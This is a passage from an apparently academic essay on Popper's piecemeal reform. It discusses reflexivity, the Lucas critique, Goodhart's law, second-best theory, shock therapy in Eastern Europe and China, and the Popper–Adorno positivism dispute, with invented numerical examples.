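Project HOPE produced disappointing results when reformers tried it in new places. A reform can also stop working where it first succeeded, because people there change their behaviour in response to it. In the invented insurance scheme, some factories began to hire through agents to avoid the charge for frequent dismissals. The ministry's earlier figures were accurate, but they described how employers behaved before they encountered the new rule.

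People's responses to a reform are a problem for stability, the assumption that lets one trial inform the next. A quick reform may be over before outside events change conditions, but speed helps less when the reform itself causes the change.

### The Oedipus effect

A prediction can alter the event it predicts, which Popper called the Oedipus effect in *The Poverty of Historicism*. In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent it, so he grows up not knowing who his father is and later kills him. A prediction can also defeat itself. If everybody believes a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they will sell on the third day, and prices will fall a day early.

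Popper recalled in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that he had for a time thought the Oedipus effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones. He gave up the idea because expectations often help to bring about what is expected in biology too. *The Poverty of Historicism* defends a single method for all the sciences, and *Popper and the Oedipus effect*, a paper from São Paulo State University, argues that he never removed the inconsistencies the effect creates in his work.

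Popper was right that humans are not the only things that react to treatment. Bacteria, for example, become resistant to antibiotics. But people, unlike bacteria, can react to a reform as soon as it is announced. An employer can change how he hires on the day a bill is published, before the reform begins. If a ministry uses that month as its baseline, the baseline will already include the response.

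### Soros's amendment to Popper

The hedge fund manager George Soros chose Popper as his tutor at the London School of Economics. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, credits Popper with noticing the Oedipus effect and builds a much broader theory on it. Soros argues that people think both to understand the world, which he calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. Each can interfere with the other, and he calls this reflexivity. For example, someone who says "I love you" may change the other person's feelings, and then their own, whereas beliefs about the rain don't affect whether it is raining. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, credits Soros with explaining reflexivity as a pair of feedback loops, while standard economics treats what people know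 and what they do as independent.

Feedback can correct mistaken beliefs, but it can also reinforce them for a while. In a housing boom, banks lend because house prices are rising, and prices rise because banks are lending. Few borrowers default during the boom, so the loans look safe in the banks' records.

Soros says that regulators usually learn from how markets react to their decisions, but that occasionally the reaction makes a mistake look correct. When the euro began, regulators treated every member government's bonds as riskless and did not require banks to hold any capital against them. Banks therefore bought the debt of weaker governments to earn slightly more interest, until the difference in interest rates almost disappeared. An official checking the results in 2006 would have found that investors trusted Greece nearly as much as Germany, and could easily have concluded that the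 rule was sound. This is worse for Popper's method than an unclear result, because the evidence supported the mistaken rule.

Soros proposed two amendments to Popper. The first was to give up the idea that natural and social science share one method, though he conceded in a postscript that separating them sharply could do more harm than good in the long run. The second concerns politics. In *Open Society*, the transcript of a 2009 lecture, Soros (2012) argues that Popper tacitly assumed people think mainly to understand reality, whereas politicians mostly want to win elections. George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 convinced Soros that voters may not mind being deceived. He concluded that free debate does not necessarily produce more far-sighted policies than a regime that suppresses dissent, and that an open society needs an explicit commitment to the truth.

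Popper was less naive than this suggests, since he knew that politicians explain their mistakes away. But the elections he relied on only help if voters can tell how a policy turned out, and Soros is right that politicians have a reason to keep them from finding out. Soros's remedy is rather weak, since he does not explain what would make a politician keep such a commitment when a rival gains by breaking it.

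Soros still used Popper's method in his work. He treated each investment as a conjecture, reconsidered it when prices moved against him, and accepted a loss if he decided he was wrong. By his own account, this succeeded in markets where he could sell quickly and at little cost, but not in private companies, where he could not. So trial and error can work even where people react to one another, at least for someone who gets fast results and can leave. A government can't leave its economy when people work out what it is doing.

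### A trade-off that disappears

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why a pattern in past data may fail once a government relies on it. His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s thought that a government could accept somewhat higher inflation in return for more jobs.

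Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued in the late 1960s that the pattern depended on surprise. Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour is cheap compared with what firms can charge, so they hire more people. Suppose that the true relation in some country is:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

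For years the central bank has aimed at 2 per cent inflation and hit it on average, though inflation was 0 per cent in some years and 4 per cent in others, so people expect 2 per cent. An economist plots the results and finds that each extra percentage point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. She fits the line "unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation", with both rates in per cent, and advises the government to hold inflation at 6 per cent, which should bring unemployment down to 4 per cent.

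| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy, low year | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Old policy, average year | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Old policy, high year | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| New policy, first year | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| New policy, later years | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Return to the old policy | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In the first year, her forecast is exactly right. Then unions and firms begin to expect 6 per cent inflation and write it into their contracts, and unemployment goes back to 6 per cent. To keep unemployment at 4 per cent, the government would have to surprise people again, with 10 per cent inflation and later 14. If it returns inflation to 2 per cent while people still expect 6, unemployment rises to 8 per cent until they adjust.

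The economist's mistake was to treat the number 7 as fixed. It was 6 plus half the inflation rate that people expected, so it rose to 9 when they expected 6 per cent instead of 2. Lucas's general point was that the equations economists estimate from past behaviour reflect how people responded to past policy, so a new policy can change the equations.

More data from the old policy would have made the economist more confident, but she would still have been wrong. Even a trial would have misled her if she had stopped it after a year. A pilot project that ends before people have adjusted can mislead in the same way, because it measures their reaction to a surprise, and people will not stay surprised by a permanent policy.

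American figures roughly fit this account. In 1969 unemployment was 3.5 per cent and inflation 5.5 per cent. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation about 9 per cent, whereas the old curve implied that inflation would fall as unemployment rose. Oil prices had also risen sharply in between, so expectations explain only part of the change.

It is also unclear how often Lucas's problem matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature in 1995 and found almost no study that demonstrated it empirically. Jesper Lindé later showed that the usual tests would often miss the problem even when it was present. His result makes the lack of evidence a much weaker reason to think the problem is rare, but it doesn't show that the problem is common.

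Lucas wanted economists to look beneath the observed pattern for things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what firms can produce. Economists who followed him usually assumed that people's expectations are right on average. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013) traces many of the failures of such models to this assumption, which leaves out mistakes that nobody can foresee or put a probability on. Soros makes the same criticism. A government can accept this criticism and still learn from the failed policy. The claim that inflation reduces unemployment turned out to be false, but the narrower claim that unexpected inflation reduces unemployment survived. This is progress in Popper's sense, though some people lose their jobs in the process.

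### When a measure becomes a target

The figures a government needs to judge a reform can also become unreliable. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control. He was writing about attempts to manage the economy by controlling the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

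Donald Campbell, whose experimental programme gave governments a way to test their reforms, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. This affects visibility as well as stability, because the reform's effects become harder to see as the government begins to rely on them.

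English ambulance services are a well-documented case. In the early 2000s the government wanted ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and managers who missed the target risked their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in 2006. In some services, a great many ambulances were recorded as arriving just under eight minutes after the call and very few just over. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Services also differed widely in how many calls they classed as life-threatening and in when they started timing.

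Some of the improvement was real. Bevan and Richard Hamblin later compared England with Scotland and Wales, where managers faced less pressure, and found that the English services did better at reaching urgent calls quickly. The target probably led to faster help for some patients, but it also made it hard to tell how many. A ministry can reduce the problem by having outsiders check a sample of records, or by tracking a measure that managers do not report themselves, such as how many patients survive.

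An indicator can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. Soros points out that in the 1970s, banks judged whether countries such as Brazil could repay by comparing the countries' debts with their output and exports. The banks' own lending improved these ratios, which encouraged more lending, until American interest rates rose and the boom ended in the debt crisis of 1982.

### Changes too ordinary to surprise anyone

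Lucas's argument matters most when a policy departs clearly from what people are used to. In *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), Eric Leeper and Tao Zha asked how far a central bank can go before its actions change what people believe about its policy. They called an intervention modest if it does not noticeably shift these beliefs. The patterns in past data should then still hold, so economists can use them to forecast the intervention's effects.

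In the invented country, inflation has been 0, 2 or 4 per cent, each with equal probability. If the central bank deliberately produces 4 per cent for one year, nobody has reason to suspect a change, since this happens by chance one year in three. People go on expecting 2 per cent, and unemployment falls to 5 per cent, as the economist's line predicts. Three such years in a row would happen by chance only one time in 27, and people would begin to suspect a new policy. If inflation were 6 per cent, they would know at once. Leeper and Zha similarly measured modesty by comparing an intervention with the random variation in past policy. In their model of the American economy, many of the changes that the Federal Reserve routinely considers were modest but still large enough to matter.

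This is a good argument for Popper. On this account, small changes are easier to learn from because people carry on as before. But a change is "small" in this sense when it doesn't surprise people, which has little to do with how many institutions it alters. A first unemployment insurance fund changes only one institution, but nobody can use past behaviour to predict how workers will respond to it.

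A series of small steps can also add up to a large change. Suppose the central bank raises inflation by half a point every year, and people always expect last year's rate. They are surprised by half a point each time, so unemployment stays at 5.75 per cent. Anyone reviewing the policy each year would find that it has worked and that inflation has barely changed. After twenty years inflation has gone from 2 to 12 per cent, and the bank can't stop raising it without losing the extra jobs. People would probably notice well before then and start to expect the increases, and then even the small gain in jobs would disappear.

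### Trying out a rule

If people respond to the policy they think they live under, a government can test that policy itself. It announces a rule, keeps it long enough for people to believe in it and adapt, and only then judges the result.

An experiment with cash payments in Kenya shows why the promise matters. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 on villages where the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult about 75 cents a day. It had promised to pay for twelve years in 44 villages and for two years in another 80. After two years, people in both groups had received the same amount, but the villages with the longer promise had gained noticeably more, including more new businesses. A government that used the two-year version to predict the effects of a permanent income would have underestimated them.

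Economists may sometimes be able to predict the effects of a new rule without trying it. Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 that they can do this in a broad class of economic models if they know how people respond to surprise policy changes and to changes announced at various times in advance. In the invented country, two extra points of inflation reduced unemployment by one point when they came as a surprise. If the central bank had also occasionally announced two extra points beforehand, the economist would have seen no effect on unemployment. She could then have worked out that a steady 6 per cent would not reduce unemployment either. Real evidence of this kind is scarce, and the result does not cover every economy, but it means that a government can learn about a large change from small trials if it announces some of them in advance and not others.

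Trials of rules are slow, and there are few of them to compare. In 1990 New Zealand became the first country to set its central bank a public inflation target, and many others followed. Inflation fell in most of them. But Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets with thirteen that had not, and found that the adopters had mostly started with worse inflation. Once they allowed for regression to the mean, the same problem that Campbell found in Connecticut, they found no clear benefit from the targets.

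More recent experience is more encouraging for piecemeal reformers. American inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022 and fell to 3 per cent within a year, while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent. Ending the inflation of the 1970s had involved a recession in which unemployment passed 10 per cent. The difference may be that in 2022 most people still expected the Federal Reserve to bring inflation back to about 2 per cent, so they did not build higher rates into their wages and prices. Supply problems left over from the pandemic were also easing, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. If trust in the target did help, a rule that people believe in can make their behaviour more stable and later trials more informative.

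### When repeated correction settles down

Even when a rule changes behaviour, a government may be able to adjust it, see how people respond, and adjust it again until little further change is needed. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They were studying machine learning systems whose predictions affect the people they are about, but the mathematics applies to any rule revised in light of its results.

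Take a bank that predicts what percentage of borrowers in a town will default, and sets its interest rate to cover the loss. A higher rate makes loans harder to repay. Suppose that 4 per cent would default even if the bank predicted no defaults at all, and that each point in the prediction adds 0.6 points:

defaults = 4 + 0.6 × prediction

The bank starts by predicting that 20 per cent of borrowers will default, and 16 per cent do. It predicts 16 per cent for the following year, and 13.6 per cent default. As the bank keeps using each year's result as its next prediction, the default rate falls to 12.2 per cent, then 11.3, and approaches 10. If the bank predicts 10 per cent, exactly 10 per cent default, so it has no reason to change anything. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, meaning a rule that is still the best choice given the behaviour it produces.

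The bank's prediction reaches 10 because people respond to it weakly enough. Each year the gap between the prediction and 10 shrinks to 0.6 of what it was. If each point of prediction added 1.2 points of defaults instead, a prediction of 20 would lead to 28, then 37.6, then 49.1, and the bank's repeated corrections would drive it out of the town.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that outcomes can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction. γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how much its slope can change when the data or the rule changes. The general theorem is that if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, and ε is less than γ/β, repeated correction leads to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, with the usual squared error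 as its loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1. In the first example, ε is 0.6.

A stable point need not be a good one. The bank's prediction of 10 per cent is accurate, but more than half of those defaults happen because of the interest it charges. The bank could never discover this by checking whether its predictions came true. Somebody would have to offer loans at a lower rate than the bank's forecast justifies and see how many people repay. Likewise, a reformer who stops once a policy's results match the forecast may have settled on a policy that causes much of the harm it was meant to manage.

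The theorem also assumes that the same rule always produces the same response. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj later extended the result to responses that build up gradually, which is closer to how people behave. But no fixed formula can account for employers who invent a new way of hiring after the ministry has written its rule.

### Keeping up with people who adapt

Trial and error therefore still works fairly well under some kinds of reflexivity. If each correction to the insurance scheme halves what employers can gain by avoiding it, the ministry will get close to a workable rule after a few rounds. If employers find a new trick each time that is worth as much as the last one, the ministry will always be correcting for the previous trick. A blueprint would not solve this problem, since the planner would have to foresee all the tricks at once.

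Revising a policy may still be much better than leaving it alone, even if the revisions always lag behind people's responses. Flu viruses change partly because people have become immune to the old ones, and the World Health Organization recommends an updated vaccine twice a year, once for each hemisphere. The vaccine never eliminates flu, but it prevents a great deal of illness because scientists can revise it about as fast as the viruses change. A parliament that takes ten years to amend its insurance law can't keep up with employers who need only a few months to adapt.

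Revising the law more often has a drawback that the vaccine makers do not face, because people also learn how often the government changes its mind. An employer who expects the charge for dismissals to disappear in two years may pay it and keep dismissing people every winter. The ministry would then see no effect and might drop the charge, although it could have worked if employers had believed it would last.

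## When one reform depends on another: second best, local peaks and reform packages

A ministry may also drop a useful measure because it tried the measure alone. It might, for instance, abandon unemployment insurance after introducing it in a country without job-matching offices. Popper's assumption of separability fails in such cases, and economists have known since the 1950s that it can fail even when a government removes an obvious fault.

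### The smoky brickworks

An efficient economy has to meet many conditions, such as the price of each good equalling what it costs society to make one more of it. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted 1973) proved that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Both men were then at the London School of Economics, where Popper taught.

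Suppose a town has a single brickworks. Buyers will take Q thousand loads a year if the price is 16 − Q pounds a load. Each load costs £4 to make, and smoke from the kilns does another £4 of harm to the neighbours. The owner charges £10 and sells 6,000 loads, which maximises his profit. The town has two problems, a monopoly that keeps bricks expensive and smoke whose harm the owner doesn't pay for.

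The council breaks up the monopoly. Competition brings the price down to £4, and sales double to 12,000 loads. The benefit to the town is what the bricks are worth to buyers, minus the cost of making them and the harm from the smoke. In thousands of pounds, this is:

net benefit = (16Q − Q²/2) − 4Q − 4Q

The part in brackets adds up the most that buyers would have paid for each load. The net benefit fell from £30,000 a year under the monopoly to £24,000 under competition, because the monopolist had also been limiting the smoke by selling fewer bricks.

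If the council can't do anything about the smoke itself, its best policy is to leave the monopoly in place and cap the price at £8. The works would then sell 8,000 loads, and the net benefit would be £32,000. An economist who considered only the cost of making bricks would recommend a price of £4.

The theorem shows that nobody can assume a single reform will help while other faults remain. It does not show that single reforms usually do harm. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* points out that adding another fault could even be an improvement, but criticizes the theory because it "amounts to filling imaginary economic boxes". The criticism has some force, since the neat brickworks figures are invented. A real council would have to estimate the harm from the smoke, and its estimate could easily be wrong by half.

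The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a government that doesn't know in which direction to depart from the textbook rule should follow the rule wherever it can, because a departure is as likely to do harm as good. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that a policy's effect depends on the context. The council, for example, does know the direction, because cheaper bricks mean more smoke.

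*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) also criticises general rules for piecemeal improvement, because the models behind them often include only a few of an economy's actual faults. Lipsey thinks practical advice needs a narrower aim than the welfare of the whole community. Popper similarly advised governments to reduce particular evils. A council that wants to reduce lung disease can find out whether it is succeeding, even if it will never know the net benefit of its policy on bricks. But it still has to watch the price of bricks, because a policy that reduces lung disease could also make houses unaffordable.

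### Peaks and valleys

In 1932 the biologist Sewall Wright pictured the possible genetic make-ups of a species as points on a map, with the height of each point showing how well the organism would survive and reproduce. Writers on politics have borrowed the picture, using each direction for a change in some policy and height for how good the resulting society is. A reformer who takes small steps and keeps only the improvements will walk uphill until every step leads down. She may then be on the highest mountain, or on a local peak, the top of a small hill separated from a much better society by a valley of worse ones.

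The town is on a local peak if it considers only two measures, breaking up the monopoly and taxing each load £4 for its smoke. (The tax moves money from the brickworks to the council, so it cancels out of the total.)

| Policy | Price per load | Loads sold | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither measure | £10 | 6,000 | £30,000 |
| Competition only | £4 | 12,000 | £24,000 |
| Smoke tax only | £12 | 4,000 | £24,000 |
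| Both measures | £8 | 8,000 | £32,000 |

The tax does harm by itself because the monopolist already sells too few bricks, and the tax leads it to sell even fewer. A council that tried each measure separately and evaluated it honestly would reject both. It would have followed Popper's method correctly but would never discover that the two measures together are an improvement.

In *We can work it out*, a later chapter of *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) uses landscapes of this kind to accuse Popper of a false dichotomy between solving single problems and a "complete reconstruction of our social world". Alexander thinks a government can also take a set of intertwined problems and look for a combination of policies that deals with them together, which he calls multifaceted social engineering. He compares it to choosing the ingredients for one dish from everything in a supermarket.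 His examples are Franklin D. Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945. Both governments had a vision of the society they wanted but did not plan every detail, and both had enthusiastic public support.

The charge applies more fairly to some of Popper's wording than to his method. Popper objected to changes so complex that nobody could disentangle causes and effects, and a council can easily keep track of two measures for one brickworks.

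Alexander's proposal has its own difficulty, because he accepts that society may get worse for a while on the way to a higher peak. Suppose the council breaks up the monopoly this year and plans to introduce the tax in three years. Until then the town is £6,000 a year worse off, and it would see the same loss if the whole plan were a mistake. Critics will say the reform has failed and the council will ask for patience, but no one can tell from the figures who is right. A government that intends to accept a temporary loss therefore has to say in advance how large it expects the loss to be and how long it should last.

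A single, modest change may also be enough to escape a local peak. The £8 cap brings the town the same £32,000 as the two measures together, so the town was stuck only until someone thought of it. Whether a policy is a local peak therefore depends on which steps people have considered, and a reformer who seems to have run out of improvements may need a new idea more than a bigger plan. However, such a step may not exist in every case.

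### The peaks that people know least

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as a landscape in which better societies are higher up. He argues that an ideal helps guide reform only if the landscape has several peaks but is regular enough for people to plan a route. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, walking uphill always leads to the top, so Sen's advice to compare the available options is enough. If the height changes at random from one spot to the next, an ideal is useless, since a society very like the ideal one could still be terrible.

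Justice may well have this kind of rough landscape. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem applies to choosing moral principles as well as policies. A society that can't satisfy one principle of an ideal may then do worse by satisfying more of the others.

Gaus's main objection to following an ideal is that people may know too little about it. They understand societies similar to their own fairly well, but their judgements become less reliable as the differences increase. If the ideal is very different from the present, it is the peak they know least about. Sometimes a clear improvement nearby lies in one direction and the ideal in another. Pursuing the ideal then means giving up a gain that people could have had soon for one that may not exist.

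This ignorance also tends to make distant peaks look higher than they are. Suppose ten societies are equally good and all very unlike ours, and we misjudge each by a different amount. The one that looks best will be the one we overrate most. Published trials exaggerate the effects of nudges for much the same reason.

Gaus's argument supports Popper's caution about distant ideals, but it doesn't solve the brickworks problem, because the better combination of policies there was close to the existing one, and the council could have worked out most of its effects in an afternoon.

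### Poland and the case for speed

After 1989 the countries of Eastern Europe had to decide how much to change at once. The American economist Jeffrey Sachs, who was advising Poland's Solidarity movement, recounts in the Tanner Lectures that he urged a rapid move to "normal" capitalism on the Western European model. Leszek Balcerowicz, the deputy prime minister in charge of the economy, began the programme on 1 January 1990. People called it shock therapy, a name Sachs considers somewhat misleading.

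Sachs and his colleague David Lipton argued in 1990 for fast reform, partly because the reforms depended on one another. If a government frees prices while each state factory remains a monopoly, the factories can charge high prices. Imports would give them competition, but firms can import freely only if they can exchange their money for foreign currency. A government will struggle to keep its currency exchangeable if it prints money to pay for subsidies. If it ends the subsidies, factories will dismiss workers, who will need unemployment insurance.

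The economist Peter Murrell, in *An Antidote to Shock Therapy*, replied with an argument taken largely from Popper. He assumed that a vast number of the possible ways to rearrange a society's institutions would be worse than the present one, that only a few would be better, and that nobody can reliably tell them apart beforehand. A radical plan would therefore probably make things worse. Much of people's knowledge is also practical and comes from working within particular institutions. A parliament can copy a foreign legal code, but the code will be of little use without judges and lawyers who have learned to apply it. Murrell compared using such knowledge under new institutions to making a statistical forecast, which becomes less accurate as it moves away from the cases already observed.

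He wanted governments to keep many controls on the old state enterprises for a while and help new private firms grow beside them. Where workers already had a large part in running factories, as in Yugoslavia and perhaps Poland, he saw no reason to end their role at the start. The new firms could compete with the worker-run ones, and people would find out which did better.

Murrell admitted that his first argument works only if existing institutions take at least some account of people's welfare. That was a lot to assume, given the problems of Soviet planning. Shock therapists could also point out that the kind of society they wanted already existed in Western Europe, where anyone could observe it. But they needed to know how to turn a planned economy into a market one, and nobody had experience of doing that.

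Lipton and Sachs also had a political reason for speed. Murrell (1993), in *What is Shock Therapy?*, quotes their view that the political situation "overwhelmingly" favoured a rapid programme. They wanted to act before managers, unions and officials could organise to stop them. Murrell considered this utopian engineering in Popper's sense, because the reformers planned a long sequence of interdependent steps in advance and tried to bypass the people affected. Popper would have worried about bypassing those people, since they are the ones who know when something is going wrong.

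### Learning before the second step

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled the choice between a "big bang", in which all reforms are introduced at once, and a gradual sequence, under uncertainty about the outcomes. A government that reforms gradually can learn from the first reform before deciding on the second, and can reverse it if the results are bad.

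A simplified example with invented numbers shows what matters. Two reforms will together be worth 10 to a country if they suit it, and there is an even chance that they will. If they don't, the government will reverse them, which costs 6 once it has done both but only 2 if it has done just one. A government that does both at once can expect to gain:

½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2

Another government starts with one reform. Half a package works badly, so it loses 1 while it waits, but it finds out whether the reforms suit the country before it goes on. It can expect:

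½ × 10 − ½ × 2 − 1 = 3

In this example, the gradual route is better whenever the loss from waiting is less than 2, which is the chance of failure multiplied by the loss avoided by turning back early, or ½ × (6 − 2). If the reforms depend on each other so much that half a package causes a loss of 3, the government should do both at once. It should also do both at once if the first reform reveals nothing about how the two would work together. The brickworks is an even harder case for gradual reform, because each measure tried alone gives a misleading result.

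So a government need not always hurry when reforms depend on each other. It has to compare what it loses by waiting with what it may learn, and with how much easier it would be to reverse the reforms early. Dewatripont and Roland also found that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that a government should begin with reforms that create supporters for later ones. A farmer who has profited from selling vegetables at a free market, for instance, may support free prices for fertiliser.

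Gradual reform may also encourage investment. After a big bang, someone thinking of building a factory may wait to see whether the new system will last, whereas under gradual reform a successful first step gives her less reason to wait. An earlier version of the paper, Dewatripont and Roland (1993), adds that this investment can make the reforms harder to reverse. That helps good reforms survive, but it could also protect mistaken ones.

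### What happened in Poland, Russia and China

Polish industrial production fell by nearly 30 per cent after the programme began. The economy started growing again in 1992, and by 1996 it was larger than in 1989, a recovery no other former communist country in Europe had matched. Supporters of shock therapy regard Poland as their strongest example.

Murrell reads the same events differently, and thinks Polish society rescued the reforms from the shock therapists. Poland had been reforming for years, and by 1989 a third of its workers were in private employment and most prices were free. After the shock, the government softened much of the programme. It raised average tariffs from 5 to 18 per cent in August 1991, and the state, managers and workers bargained over the future of each large firm, in place of quick mass privatisation.

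This is plausible, but it attributes everything that went well to gradual change and the rest to the shock. In January 1990 the government cut its spending, halved the real value of the money supply and opened the country to imports. Popper's own complaint about big reforms applies, since nobody can say how much each change contributed to the slump or the recovery.

Russia began its programme in January 1992 with much less preparation. Its reformers cut the real money supply by about 70 per cent in three months, hoping that factories short of money would become more efficient. Many factories instead stopped paying one another. Russia had no working bankruptcy procedure to close the worst of them, so the unpaid bills threatened good firms as well as bad ones. The shared threat united the managers against the government, which was soon lending to their factories again.

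The episode supports Lipton and Sachs to the extent that tight money failed because another reform was missing. But it also shows a limit to their advice, because a package can't take effect all at once if some of its parts take years to build. A central bank can tighten credit in a day, while a country needs years to train judges and accountants to handle bankruptcies.

Some of shock therapy's defenders say that Russia never really applied it. Murrell replies that President Boris Yeltsin could act freely for a year and put believers in the approach in charge of economic policy. If they still couldn't carry it out, he considers that a fault in the theory.

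China did much better than either country while it was reforming, and it started without a grand plan. Its leaders approved local experiments and spread those that worked. Peasants in Anhui province divided collective land among households in the late 1970s, and other provinces copied them when harvests rose. In the 1980s the government let many state firms sell whatever they produced beyond their planned quota at market prices. A mine still had to deliver, say, 100 tonnes of coal at the old low price, so factories that relied on cheap coal still got it. But the mine now had a reason to dig more. This avoided a valley, because the market could grow without first taking anything away from those who depended on the plan. The two prices also made some officials rich, because they could buy coal at the low price and resell it at the high one.

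In 1988 China's leaders announced that they would free most of the remaining prices. People rushed to withdraw their savings and buy up goods, and the leaders abandoned the plan within weeks.

China's success is weaker evidence for gradualism than it looks, because the structure of its economy may have mattered more than the speed of reform. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in farming when the reforms began, compared with about 14 per cent in the Soviet Union. China could grow by letting peasants move into new workshops, while Russia had to change factories that already employed most of its workers. Vietnam, which was also mostly rural, freed nearly all its prices in 1989 and kept growing.

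East Germany is also hard to interpret. Murrell cites it as the most complete application of the radical model and the worst economic disaster in Europe since the war. But East German wages were converted into West German marks at one to one and then rose quickly, which would have ruined many factories under any programme. Comparing fast and slow reformers is also difficult, because a country with a popular new government and some experience of markets was more likely to attempt a fast reform and more likely to do well whatever it attempted.

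The politics of rapid reform are also disputed. Bolivia stopped a hyperinflation in 1985 with a sudden package of measures. That September, the government declared a state of siege and sent union leaders into internal exile, which weakens Bolivia as a counterexample to Popper's fear that sweeping change requires a dictator. Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, who helped design the package and later became president, nevertheless claims in PBS's *Shock Therapy* that Bolivia was the first country to stop hyperinflation this way in a democracy without violating human rights.

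### A package as an experiment

Popper's best reply is that a package can be a piecemeal reform too. A government can try several connected measures together, limit what they affect, say what would count as failure and revise them afterwards. The brickworks council could introduce competition and the smoke tax on the same day and review both after two years. If scope and revisability are treated separately, such a package can count as piecemeal because it is wider than a single measure but not much harder to correct.

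Researchers have tested packages in this way. In Ghana, Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and colleagues randomly chose some very poor households to receive livestock together with training, regular visits and help with saving. Other households received only goats, or only a savings account. The full package brought lasting gains, but neither the goats nor the savings account did alone. A charity that had tested only those two parts would probably have dropped both.

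A trial can compare every combination of measures only if there are few measures. Two measures make four combinations, as in the table for the brickworks, but ten make 1,024. A government with ten connected reforms therefore has to rely on theory to decide which belong together, and its theory may be wrong. This limits Popper's reply, but the problem is at least as serious for anyone who wants to change a hundred institutions at once.

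Alexander's examples fit Popper's reply rather well. The Supreme Court struck down the New Deal's main industrial programme in 1935, and most of the other measures continued without it. Congress passed the Social Security Act that year without covering farm and domestic workers, and began to include them in 1950. In Britain, the Conservatives who replaced Attlee sold most of the steel industry back to private owners but kept the National Health Service. If people could remove parts of these packages and keep the rest, the parts did not depend on one another very closely. Roosevelt and Attlee may have carried out many piecemeal reforms at once, helped by a crisis that made voters willing to accept them.

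Poland shows that voters can correct even a very large package. In September 1993 they voted out the parties that had enacted the reforms. The next government, led by former communists, kept most of the new economy while promising to soften its effects. This was possible partly because critics could speak freely throughout, and partly because the reformers had left most big state firms to deal with later, one at a time.

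Popper's argument therefore allows some institutions to depend on each other, as long as they fall into groups small enough that people can change a whole group at once and still trace the results. If every institution depended closely on all the others, people would have to change the whole society at once. Some of Popper's critics in Frankfurt believed something very like this.

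## The positivism dispute: whether small reforms can reach systemic ills

In October 1961 Popper debated one of these Frankfurt critics, Theodor Adorno, at a meeting of German sociologists in Tübingen. Adorno was a leading member of the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers and social scientists who drew on Hegel and Marx. He thought the gravest harms of modern society were systemic ills, which arise from how a whole social order works and not from any single institution. If he was right, a government could improve its institutions one at a time and still leave the worst harms in place.

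The organisers had asked Popper to speak on the logic of the social sciences, and he presented 27 theses. He argued that social scientists, like physicists, should start from problems and learn by conjecture and refutation. Adorno agreed with much of this. Both men valued criticism and distrusted sociologists who merely collected facts. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf complained in his report that the session lacked intensity and that a listener might have thought the two speakers agreed. His report appears in *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (Adorno, Albert and colleagues, 1976), the English edition of a collection published in German in 1969.

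The disagreement came out only at the end, when a question turned the discussion to politics. Adorno said that anyone who behaved as if he could change the world tomorrow would be a liar. Popper thought that such pessimism came from disappointed revolutionary hopes, and that a person content with small steps could be an optimist. He had already written to Adorno that he believed they lived in "the best world which ever existed". Adorno found this hard to accept about the society that had produced Auschwitz.

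Adorno believed that the whole of society was at fault and that nobody was in a position to change it. He therefore did not recommend revolution in place of reform, and he had no remedy of his own to offer.

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, continued the argument by criticising Popper in 1963. The philosopher Hans Albert defended Popper the next year, and Habermas and Albert then each wrote another reply.

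### A dispute without positivists

The 1969 collection annoyed Popper. In *Reason or Revolution?* (1970), he pointed out that his own address took up only 20 pages while Adorno's new introductory essays took up about 100, and that nobody in the book seriously discussed any of his theses. He also objected to the title, because he was the supposed positivist.

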